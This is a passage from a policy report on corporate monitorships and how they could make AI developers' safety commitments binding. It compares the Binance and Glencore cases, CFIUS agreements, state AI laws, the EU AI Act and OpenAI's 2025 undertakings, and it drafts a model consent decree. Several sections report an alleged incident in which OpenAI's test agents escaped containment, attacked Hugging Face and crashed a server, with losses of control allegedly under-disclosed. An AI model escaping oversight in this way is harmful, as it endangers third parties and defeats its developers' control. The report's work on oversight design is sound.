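Starling Insights' *US DOJ Probes Whether Iran Used Binance to Evade Sanctions* (2026) asks whether either monitor had spoken to these investigators. If so, the agencies may have known about the flows long before the public did. Otherwise, the monitors missed the best-informed people in the company. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because the monitors' reports are confidential. The monitors may also have had trouble getting information from Binance. Casten and Meeks (2026), writing with other Democratic members of Congress, cited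 reports that the company had blocked many of Sullivan & Cromwell's earlier requests for information.

No public document appears to settle whether the Justice Department's monitor still works at Binance. Bloomberg's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025) reported in September 2025 that prosecutors were discussing dropping the requirement. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site, then described only the Treasury's monitor as active. In April 2026, Blumenthal (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's investigations subcommittee, asked the department whether it had discussed ending the monitorship early and whether Binance had obstructed it. *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors* (Weiss, 2026) reported that McLeod, Levin and both agencies did not immediately answer questions from the press. In September 2026, *Binance Is Under Federal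 Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) reported that Binance was still under a court-ordered monitor.

The Treasury's monitor at Binance is due to stay until 2029. In May 2026 the department asked the company for records and employee interviews, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). Binance said it was committed to cooperating with the monitor.

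The Justice Department is now investigating as well. In September it said companies had used Binance to move $1.5 billion to Iran (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*). Prosecutors asked to seize $61 million that they trace to black-market sales of Iranian oil. In October Tysen Duva, the head of the Criminal Division, confirmed an investigation that includes whether Binance has kept to its 2023 settlement, but he did not say it had broken the terms. FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026) notes that prosecutors have accused neither Binance nor its staff of wrongdoing and may never do so. If they find a breach, they could revive the settled charges and seek billions of dollars more (채, 2026, *美 법무부, 바이낸스 43억 달러 합의 이행 조사*).

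The department considered removing Binance's monitor in 2025, and a year later it was checking whether the company had complied. It would be in a much better position if, before the talks about removing the monitor began, it had published a finding on which of Binance's controls worked.

### Why the Justice Department sent monitors home

Binance's talks took place while the Justice Department was cutting back on monitorships more widely. In early 2025 the department reviewed its existing monitorships. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise*, officials told monitors to stop work, questioned them about their budgets, and met companies and monitors separately to hear each side's case. Prentice and Lynch (2025), in *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say*, reported that the department's new leaders were skeptical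 of monitors and that companies were pressing to get rid of them.

The mining and trading company Glencore was among the first to benefit. In 2022 it had agreed to pay more than $1 billion over foreign bribery and market manipulation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Notice Concerning Defendant's Monitor* (2025) told a Connecticut court on March 19 that prosecutors had "assessed the facts and circumstances" and were ending the monitorship that day. The notice does not mention what the monitor had found or whether Glencore had improved.

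The department also ended monitorships at a subsidiary of the British bank NatWest and at the shipbuilder Austal USA, after both agreed to report more about their own compliance. It kept the monitorships at the Canadian bank TD, which had only recently pleaded guilty, and at the military housing company Balfour Beatty Communities, where monitoring was due to last until mid-2026. These different outcomes suggest that officials looked at individual cases. But they kept their reasons private, so outsiders can't tell whether a monitorship ended early because the company reformed quickly or because it lobbied well.

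The Justice Department's May 2025 memo on monitors acknowledged that they can help prevent repeat offenses, but warned that they can "impose substantial expense and interfere with lawful business operations". CryptoSlate's *Binance approaches deal with DOJ to drop outside monitor* reports that monitoring cost Glencore's units $142 million in 2023 and 2024, or almost $200,000 a day. A company that has fixed its problems should not have to keep paying such costs.

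Ending a monitorship early can therefore be sensible, and the prospect gives a company a reason to reform faster, provided that early release depends on reform. When prosecutors can end the arrangement at their discretion and without explanation, the company has at least as much reason to spend money on lobbyists as on controls. Casten and Meeks suspect political influence in the case of Binance, which has business ties to a cryptocurrency company backed by President Trump's family. Trump also pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, in October 2025. These facts don't prove that politics influenced the monitorship, but a published decision based on evidence would make the suspicion easier to test.

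### Agreements that nobody ends

CFIUS has the opposite problem. Most of its agreements have no end date, so they continue until someone acts to end them. Freshfields' *After the mitigation boom* (2026) calls the outdated ones "zombie" agreements. The law firm advises companies that want to get out of them, but ending agreements that no longer reduce a risk would also serve the government's interests, because officials could spend the time on those that do.

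Newer laws overlap with some older mitigation agreements. Since April 2025, for example, Justice Department rules have restricted transactions that would give certain countries access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. A company that promised CFIUS in 2017 to keep such data away from those countries may now have to follow two sets of restrictions and file two sets of reports.

Most agreements can be changed or ended when they are "no longer necessary" for national security, and in 2026 CFIUS openly invited companies to request this. Freshfields recommends that a company start with a short memo that lists each obligation, the risk it was meant to address, and what has since reduced that risk. If the agencies aren't ready to end the agreement, the company can propose dropping the most burdensome terms first, as a step toward a full exit. The agencies may know of threats that the company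 does not, so simply asserting that the risk has gone is unlikely to persuade them.

CFIUS ended 25 agreements in 2024, a record, and 23 in 2025. Because it kept adding new ones, the total fell only from 246 to 234 over the two years. Ending outdated agreements would also give inspectors only modestly more time for the others. At the 2025 rate of site visits, ending another 50 would shorten the average wait between visits from about six years to about four and a half.

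An AI agreement could become outdated much sooner. A developer might have to keep running a test that gives the same result for every new model, while nobody tests for an ability that appeared last month. If each test had an expiry date but the duty to test did not, someone would have to review the list of tests.

### Do monitorships work?

Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. This is a share of settlements, so it doesn't show what share of companies offend again, though people often cite it as evidence that settlements fail. It also combines companies that had monitors with companies that did not.

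The accounting researchers Lindsey Gallo, Kendall Lynch and Rimmy Tomy made a more useful comparison in a 2023 study of companies that had avoided prosecution through settlements, some with a monitor and some without. Having a monitor was associated with 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was on site, but the improvement did not last after the monitor left.

Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke, describes the same pattern in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, February 2026). The limited research suggests that violations may fall during a monitorship but that the effect often fades. Root Martinez thinks one reason may be that many scandals grow out of a company's culture, for example when managers reward results and ignore the compliance staff. Yet governments tend to choose lawyers and former prosecutors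 as monitors, even when the failure lay in engineering or finance. At Volkswagen, which had cheated on diesel emissions tests, the monitor's job did include culture, including how leaders answered for failures and how staff reported problems.

A simpler possible explanation for the fading effect is that employees behave better only while they expect someone to check. If so, keeping some chance of inspection would matter more than changing the culture. The published averages cannot show which explanation is right.

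The federal government has also used consent decrees to supervise reforms at police departments it sued over patterns of abuse. In 2017 the criminologists Zachary Powell, Michele Meitl and John Worrall compared 23 departments before and after their decrees, and estimated that the risk of civil rights lawsuits was 23% to 36% lower afterwards. In 2020 Li Sian Goh found that federal intervention with a court-appointed monitor was associated with about 29% fewer police killings. Investigations and agreements without such a monitor had no clear effect.

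Goh's result is more relevant because it suggests that monitoring has an effect beyond that of the promise itself. But a police department is very different from a software company, and a voluntary evaluator at an AI developer has no recourse comparable to a judge's power to hold a city in contempt.

### Why the worst offenders distort the numbers

Governments send monitors to the companies they trust least rather than assigning them at random, which can make an effective monitor look useless. This is a problem for all these studies.

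Suppose 100 companies have committed serious offenses, and 40 of them would offend again without monitors. With monitors, only 30 do. Another 100 companies have committed minor offenses and receive no monitors, and 10 of them offend again. A comparison of the two groups would show that monitored companies reoffend three times as often, even though monitoring reduced the number of repeat offenders in the first group by a quarter.

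Comparing an organization before and after monitoring can make monitoring look more effective than it was. A police department that normally faces 20 lawsuits a year might attract federal attention after a bad year with 35. If it returns to 20 the next year, lawsuits have fallen by 43% without any reform. Good studies reduce this error by using several years of data and comparing similar organizations, but they can't rule out every other difference between the organizations.

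Violation counts are also an unreliable measure of conduct, because they can rise while conduct improves. A monitor may uncover offenses that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The Gujarat experiment avoided most of these problems by assigning factories to the new rules at random and measuring pollution directly. Prosecutors are unlikely to assign monitors to serious offenders at random, but they could randomly choose which of several similar companies get a year of surprise checks after their monitors leave, then see whether improvement lasts longer at those companies. There are too few frontier AI developers for such an experiment, so AI agreements will have to rely on evidence from other industries and on direct tests of each developer.

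Monitors probably reduce violations by a meaningful amount while they are present, but the current evidence does not justify assuming that the reduction will last.

### When an AI developer's monitor should leave

A fixed end date for monitoring suits AI badly, because in two years a developer might release eight major models or one, and its safeguards might be much better or obsolete. A good record may also be weak evidence about the future. METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly because their abilities were limited, so if a monitor left because of that finding, the reason for leaving could disappear with the next model.

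An agreement could instead let continuous monitoring end when the developer has met a set of tested conditions. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. The monitor has followed at least three major releases from training to public use, however long that takes.
2. The developer's own controls have caught a series of harmless violations that the monitor staged without warning.
3. The developer's staff found and reported at least four in five of the past year's serious problems before the monitor did.
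4. Employees have been able to speak to the monitor freely, and the developer has not refused any request without a reason that an outside reviewer accepted.

Testing the second condition takes many staged violations. Controls that miss one violation in ten would still catch three out of three about 73% of the time. To be 95% confident that the controls miss fewer than one in ten, the monitor would have to stage 29 violations and see the controls catch all of them. The staged violations should also vary, because 29 versions of the same trick would provide little evidence about other kinds of violation.

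The third condition gives the developer a reason to look for its own faults. But the developer could report many trivial problems to raise its score, so the monitor should decide which ones are serious. Boeing would have struggled to meet the condition, because it had hundreds of reports about stamping and did not test whether its response was working.

Since the effect of monitoring seems to fade, the monitor should withdraw in stages. Unannounced visits could replace the permanent team for the next two major releases. Full monitoring would resume if a model crossed a new danger threshold, a serious incident occurred, or the developer replaced its safety leadership or weakened its framework. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shows why a change of ownership should also trigger full monitoring. Any suspended sanction should stay in force for at least a year after the last visit, so that it can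 still be imposed if evidence surfaces late, as it did at Boeing.

Conditions can also trap a company in monitoring. Oakland's police department was still under court oversight more than 20 years after a 2003 settlement that set out the reforms it had to complete. A monitor who charges by the hour has little reason to declare the job finished, so a public authority should decide when monitoring ends, after hearing from both sides. After four years, for example, it could be required to name the conditions the developer still fails or let the monitoring end. It should publish its reasons whether it ends the monitoring early, on time or late.

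Ending oversight in stages also helps. In 2002 a judge freed Pittsburgh's police bureau from most of its consent decree but kept the part covering the city's complaint investigation office, which had a large backlog. The Vera Institute of Justice later found that most of the bureau's reforms had survived. Similarly, an AI developer that had proved its model weights were secure could stop reporting on them while the monitor kept checking its agents.

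Today's embedded evaluators work under much looser terms, on short projects or with access the developer can end when it chooses. A developer could improve on this without any new law by agreeing to give six months' notice before ending an evaluation, keep access unchanged during that time, and let the evaluator publish a final report on what it had not finished checking.

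## Legal routes to a binding, monitored AI commitment

An AI developer that already sells its models is rarely in ZTE's position or awaiting merger approval, so a government that wants to monitor it has to offer something else the developer wants, such as an end to a lawsuit, access to a market, or protection from future claims. In early December 2026, the main routes compared as follows.

| Route | Who can enforce it | Who checks | What a breach can cost |
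|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and nuisance law | The FTC, state attorneys general, sometimes private groups | Government investigators, or a monitor if a settlement appoints one | In California, $2,500 per violation, restitution, lost profits and court orders |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | No required outsider | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state attorney general | A new state office, but no required auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
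| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The state attorney general | An independent auditor every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or removal from the market |
| OpenAI's 2025 undertakings | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | A committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit board | No stated penalty |
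| Bills in Congress | A new federal regulator | Licensed private verifiers or government evaluators | A blocked model, among other things |
| Opt-in liability protection | The body that authorizes the verifiers | A private verifier | Loss of the protection |

### Suing over public promises

A developer is mostly free to say nothing about its safety practices, but it may break consumer protection law if it describes them falsely. This can make a voluntary commitment enforceable without a new AI law.

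The FTC sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, according to Axios reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares what a company told people with what it did. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement until it has obtained an order and the company has broken it. This is why Facebook's $5 billion penalty came seven years after its first order.

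California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27.

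Bonta wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company. The penalties would depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. Together, the defendants would owe $100,000 if the court counted 20 misleading statements, but $500 million if it counted 100,000 misled Californians.

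An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed to the independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

A developer can comply with deception law by promising less, which is a weakness of this route. Bonta's other claim, public nuisance, avoids this problem because it concerns danger to the public rather than the accuracy of a statement, but it is a less familiar way to regulate software testing. If the two sides settle, OpenAI might accept a consent decree with a monitor to avoid a trial.

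Other states have also made demands. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that in early August, 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop its riskiest internal hacking tests until it showed that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way". The quoted condition does not specify who would judge whether OpenAI had met it, but a monitor could do so.

A private lawsuit could also lead to a decree. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings about the technology.

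A judge seems unlikely to halt an industry on those grounds, and private plaintiffs under that law must first show that they lost money or property. A settlement that imposed monitoring seems more plausible. One advantage over Bonta's case is that a decree would bind all five developers, so none would be restricted while the others raced ahead. But the developers may not fear losing this suit enough to settle.

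### State AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework called for. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). SB 53 does not require an outside auditor, who could at least have given the attorney general an independent reading of the disputed framework text.

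Three months later OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compared it with the older Preparedness Framework. The older document covers models that OpenAI uses only internally and commits the company to working with outside testers. The newer one mostly covers models released to others, and under it OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. Anthropic had done much the same. A law that makes a company's own promises binding therefore gives the company a reason to write narrower ones.

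New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The Illinois law's disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

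The framework has to cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so an Illinois auditor could look at the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the developer hires the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as with licensed verifiers. The maximum fine is also small. At $3 million, it is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

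OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, while the trade group Chamber of Progress called its audits "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Legislators amended the bill to clarify who may audit and what an audit should include, according to the local radio station Rewind 93.5. The trade group's criticism is still valid, because a developer that writes itself a modest framework will find the audit easier to pass.

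### Europe's stronger powers

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for the most capable general models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Developers can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. Because few evaluators are available, the second exception could matter a good deal.

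Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the European market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 200 times the top fine for a violation in Illinois.

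These powers give Europe leverage similar to what a regulator has over companies awaiting merger approval, because developers want to sell there. They also apply to companies that refused to sign the code. They are probably weaker against a model that a developer keeps for its own use in California, which matters because some of the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

### What OpenAI promised two states

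The undertakings OpenAI gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025 are the closest thing in AI to a CFIUS mitigation agreement. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which controlled a for-profit business. In 2024 it planned to free the business from that control. State attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta could therefore object to the plan. After more than a year of review, both let OpenAI restructure in return for the undertakings.

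The fullest text is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms. On governance and safety, OpenAI undertook the following:

- The nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of shares. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give those shares up.
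- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and publishes the charter it will follow. On safety and security, its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and see what its directors see. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.
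- Most of the company's directors are independent, and people who sit on both boards take yearly training on their duties to the mission.
- The company gives the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. The nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about this.
- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create new shares that vote on directors.
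- OpenAI keeps working to reduce risks to teenagers and others, and keeps both headquarters in California.

The undertakings on notice and oversight are shorter:

- California gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker appointment rights or a move out of the state. It also gets advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority.
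- Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.
- The company's senior managers are available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations.
- The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice.
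- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

The terms on corporate control are fairly precise, and an outsider could check most of them from company documents. The safety terms are much looser. The memorandum does not define "safety and security", so it is unclear which decisions the committee must approve. No independent party checks how the committee does its work, and the paid experts review transactions, not models. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Bonta could ask the court to enforce it, but reversing a restructuring after investors have bought in would be extremely disruptive.

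Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter has since provided some evidence that it has, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the safety committee twice formally requested a delay to a model and that nobody pushed back.

The coalition Not For Private Gain points out that, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to a test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After agents crashed a server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed hacking tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee, whose members are all part-time directors. The coalition also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff.

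OpenAI named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second nonprofit-only director on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum because the other nine directors still sit on both boards. But the appointment fulfilled OpenAI's promise, and the states needed to ask for a more independent board if they wanted one.

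Delaware served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI a year after approving the deal, as Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Bonta's lawsuit relies on unfair competition and nuisance law rather than the memorandum. He also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the 2025 memorandum had included a right to inspect incident records, both sides might have avoided this dispute.

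### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The regulator could attach conditions to its approval, so each major release would put the developer under the same pressure as a company waiting for a merger to be approved. But the developer could still use the model internally while it waited, unless the conditions on its previous model covered internal use.

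The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR at Anthropic, they would not need the company's invitation, so they would be much more like bank examiners or resident nuclear inspectors. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, the kind of action that affected Hugging Face. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and the government would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.

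### Offering something in return

Governments can also offer a benefit that a developer keeps only while it accepts oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorize several competing private bodies to set and check safety practices. A developer that chose to join one would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse its models. Claims under other laws, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, could continue.

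Ball proposes that a private body oversee companies rather than individual models, because developers update models almost weekly and a definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. The body could therefore examine internal models as well as released ones.

The value of the offer to a developer depends on the lawsuits it prevents. A developer that expects courts to award $1 billion over misuse of its models has a strong reason to join and stay in good standing, while one that expects courts to blame the users gives up little by staying out. Protection can also leave victims without compensation, so a legislature should at least require developers to carry insurance before protecting them. Besides California's failed bill and Connecticut's pilot, Virginia has told a state commission to study this kind of protection, according to AI Frontiers.

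A legislature could instead reduce paperwork for companies that accept binding commitments. One Illinois General Assembly bill would treat certain developers as meeting a state requirement if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety rules or signed a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. That would give companies some reason to sign a contract they are free to refuse.

Government contracts and licences could carry similar conditions. An agency buying an AI system could require the developer to admit a monitor, and could end the contract after a serious breach. This works best with a company that needs the contract. A developer with enough private customers could decline it, and the agency might lose both the monitor and access to the best model. A condition on a licence to run a very large data center would be harder to avoid, but would require a law creating the licence.

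### A model agreement

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue faces a lawsuit like California's and wants to go public next year. It settles the lawsuit on these terms. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Form: A judge enters the settlement as a consent decree. Any change needs the judge's approval and 30 days' public notice.
2. Promise: The developer tests an unreleased model's hacking ability only on a network cut off from the internet, with automated monitoring of everything the agents do. If an agent gets out, staff stop all such tests within an hour. The developer also completes an agreed set of safety tests before anyone outside the testing team uses a new model, including its own employees.
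3. Monitor: The judge picks from candidates proposed by both sides and by an independent technical body. The developer pays three years of fees into a court account in advance and cannot dismiss the monitor.
4. Access: The monitor can see whatever the developer's own risk team can see, speak privately to any employee, and get computing bills directly from the cloud provider.
5. Reports: The attorney general receives a full report every quarter, and the public a redacted one. The monitor must report any serious problem that remains unfixed after 14 business days.
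6. Sanction: The developer puts $500 million in escrow. It keeps the interest, and must refill the account within 30 days of any penalty.
7. End: The decree ends when the developer meets tested conditions, not on a fixed date.

| Breach | Taken from escrow | Other consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A late report or delayed access | $1 million a day | None |
| A safeguard failure that the developer reports promptly | $5 million | The affected tests stop until the monitor confirms the repair |
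| A safeguard failure that the monitor finds first | $50 million | The same |
| Using or releasing a model without the agreed tests | $250 million | The developer withdraws the model until it passes |
| Lying to the monitor or destroying records | $500 million | No new models for 90 days |

Penalties have to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. If a breach brings a profit *G* and the monitor catches it with probability *p*, the penalty must be greater than *G* ÷ *p*. Suppose skipping the tests would get a model out a month early, for an extra profit of $100 million, and the monitor has a 50% chance of noticing. The penalty then has to exceed $200 million. Illinois's $3 million would not deter this developer even if it were certain to be caught. If better access raised the monitor's chance of noticing to 80%, the penalty would only have to exceed $125 million.

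The government must also be willing to impose the sanction. President Trump reversed the ban on ZTE within weeks, but this sanction would not shut down the developer, because customers could keep using every model that passed its tests.

To limit political bargaining, the monitor would establish the facts, the attorney general would ask for the penalty, and the judge would decide within ten working days. An attorney general who chose not to ask for a penalty would have to publish the reason. A president could not waive a state decree, but Congress might pass a law overriding it.

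The 90-day freeze is probably the strongest deterrent, because $500 million is only 2.5% of this developer's yearly revenue. It is also the hardest penalty to use. If a rival were about to release a better model, 90 days could cost billions, so the judge would want very clear proof of a lie. The decree could let the judge shorten the freeze for a minor falsehood but not cancel it.

OpenAI may soon be in a similar position to this imaginary developer. It reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain. Economic Security California belongs to a coalition urging Bonta to revisit the 2025 agreement. Its representative Teri Olle called the unresolved questions a "potential liability for all current and future OpenAI investors" in a statement from the Economic Security Project. Companies dislike going public with an unresolved state lawsuit, so California may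 have more bargaining power before OpenAI sells shares than afterward.

### Objections

Some of the risk of capture, in which the regulator starts serving the company, comes from relying on others for expertise. An attorney general's lawyers will rely on the monitor to explain the technology, and the monitor may rely on the developer. Paying the monitor from a court-controlled account removes the financial pressure but not this reliance. The decree could set aside money for a second team to repeat a random sample of the monitor's tests, as engineering colleges did for pollution audits in Gujarat.

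Smaller companies worry about cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost the smallest developer covered by SB 315 at most 0.12% of its annual revenue. That is affordable, and firms below the revenue threshold pay nothing. But the threshold would miss a start-up that raised billions of dollars and trained a dangerous model before earning any revenue. To include such start-ups, a law could cover any company that spends above a set amount on training.

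Political misuse is a more serious danger. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI asked for the names of everyone who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web. Investigators may want those people as witnesses, but employees may take the request as a warning to keep quiet. The FTC also plans to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), and this could make developers warier of hosting evaluators. An official who disliked a company's politics could use a monitor to search for embarrassing information unrelated to the agreement. The model agreement limits this risk by listing what counts as a breach and leaving penalties to a judge. It should also forbid the attorney general from using the monitor's access for any other investigation, unless the monitor finds evidence of a crime.

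Developers also argue that binding one of them helps its foreign rivals. Foreign companies that sell in Europe or the regulated states have to follow the same laws, but a consent decree binds only the company that signed it. How much a decree disadvantages that company depends on what it promised. Keeping hacking tests off the internet and monitoring the agents should slow a developer very little, and OpenAI's failure to contain its agents slowed its research. But if a developer promised to stop training at some level of ability, a rival could use the time to overtake it. Such a promise would need to bind the main competitors together, including those in China, so one state's decree is a poor tool for it.
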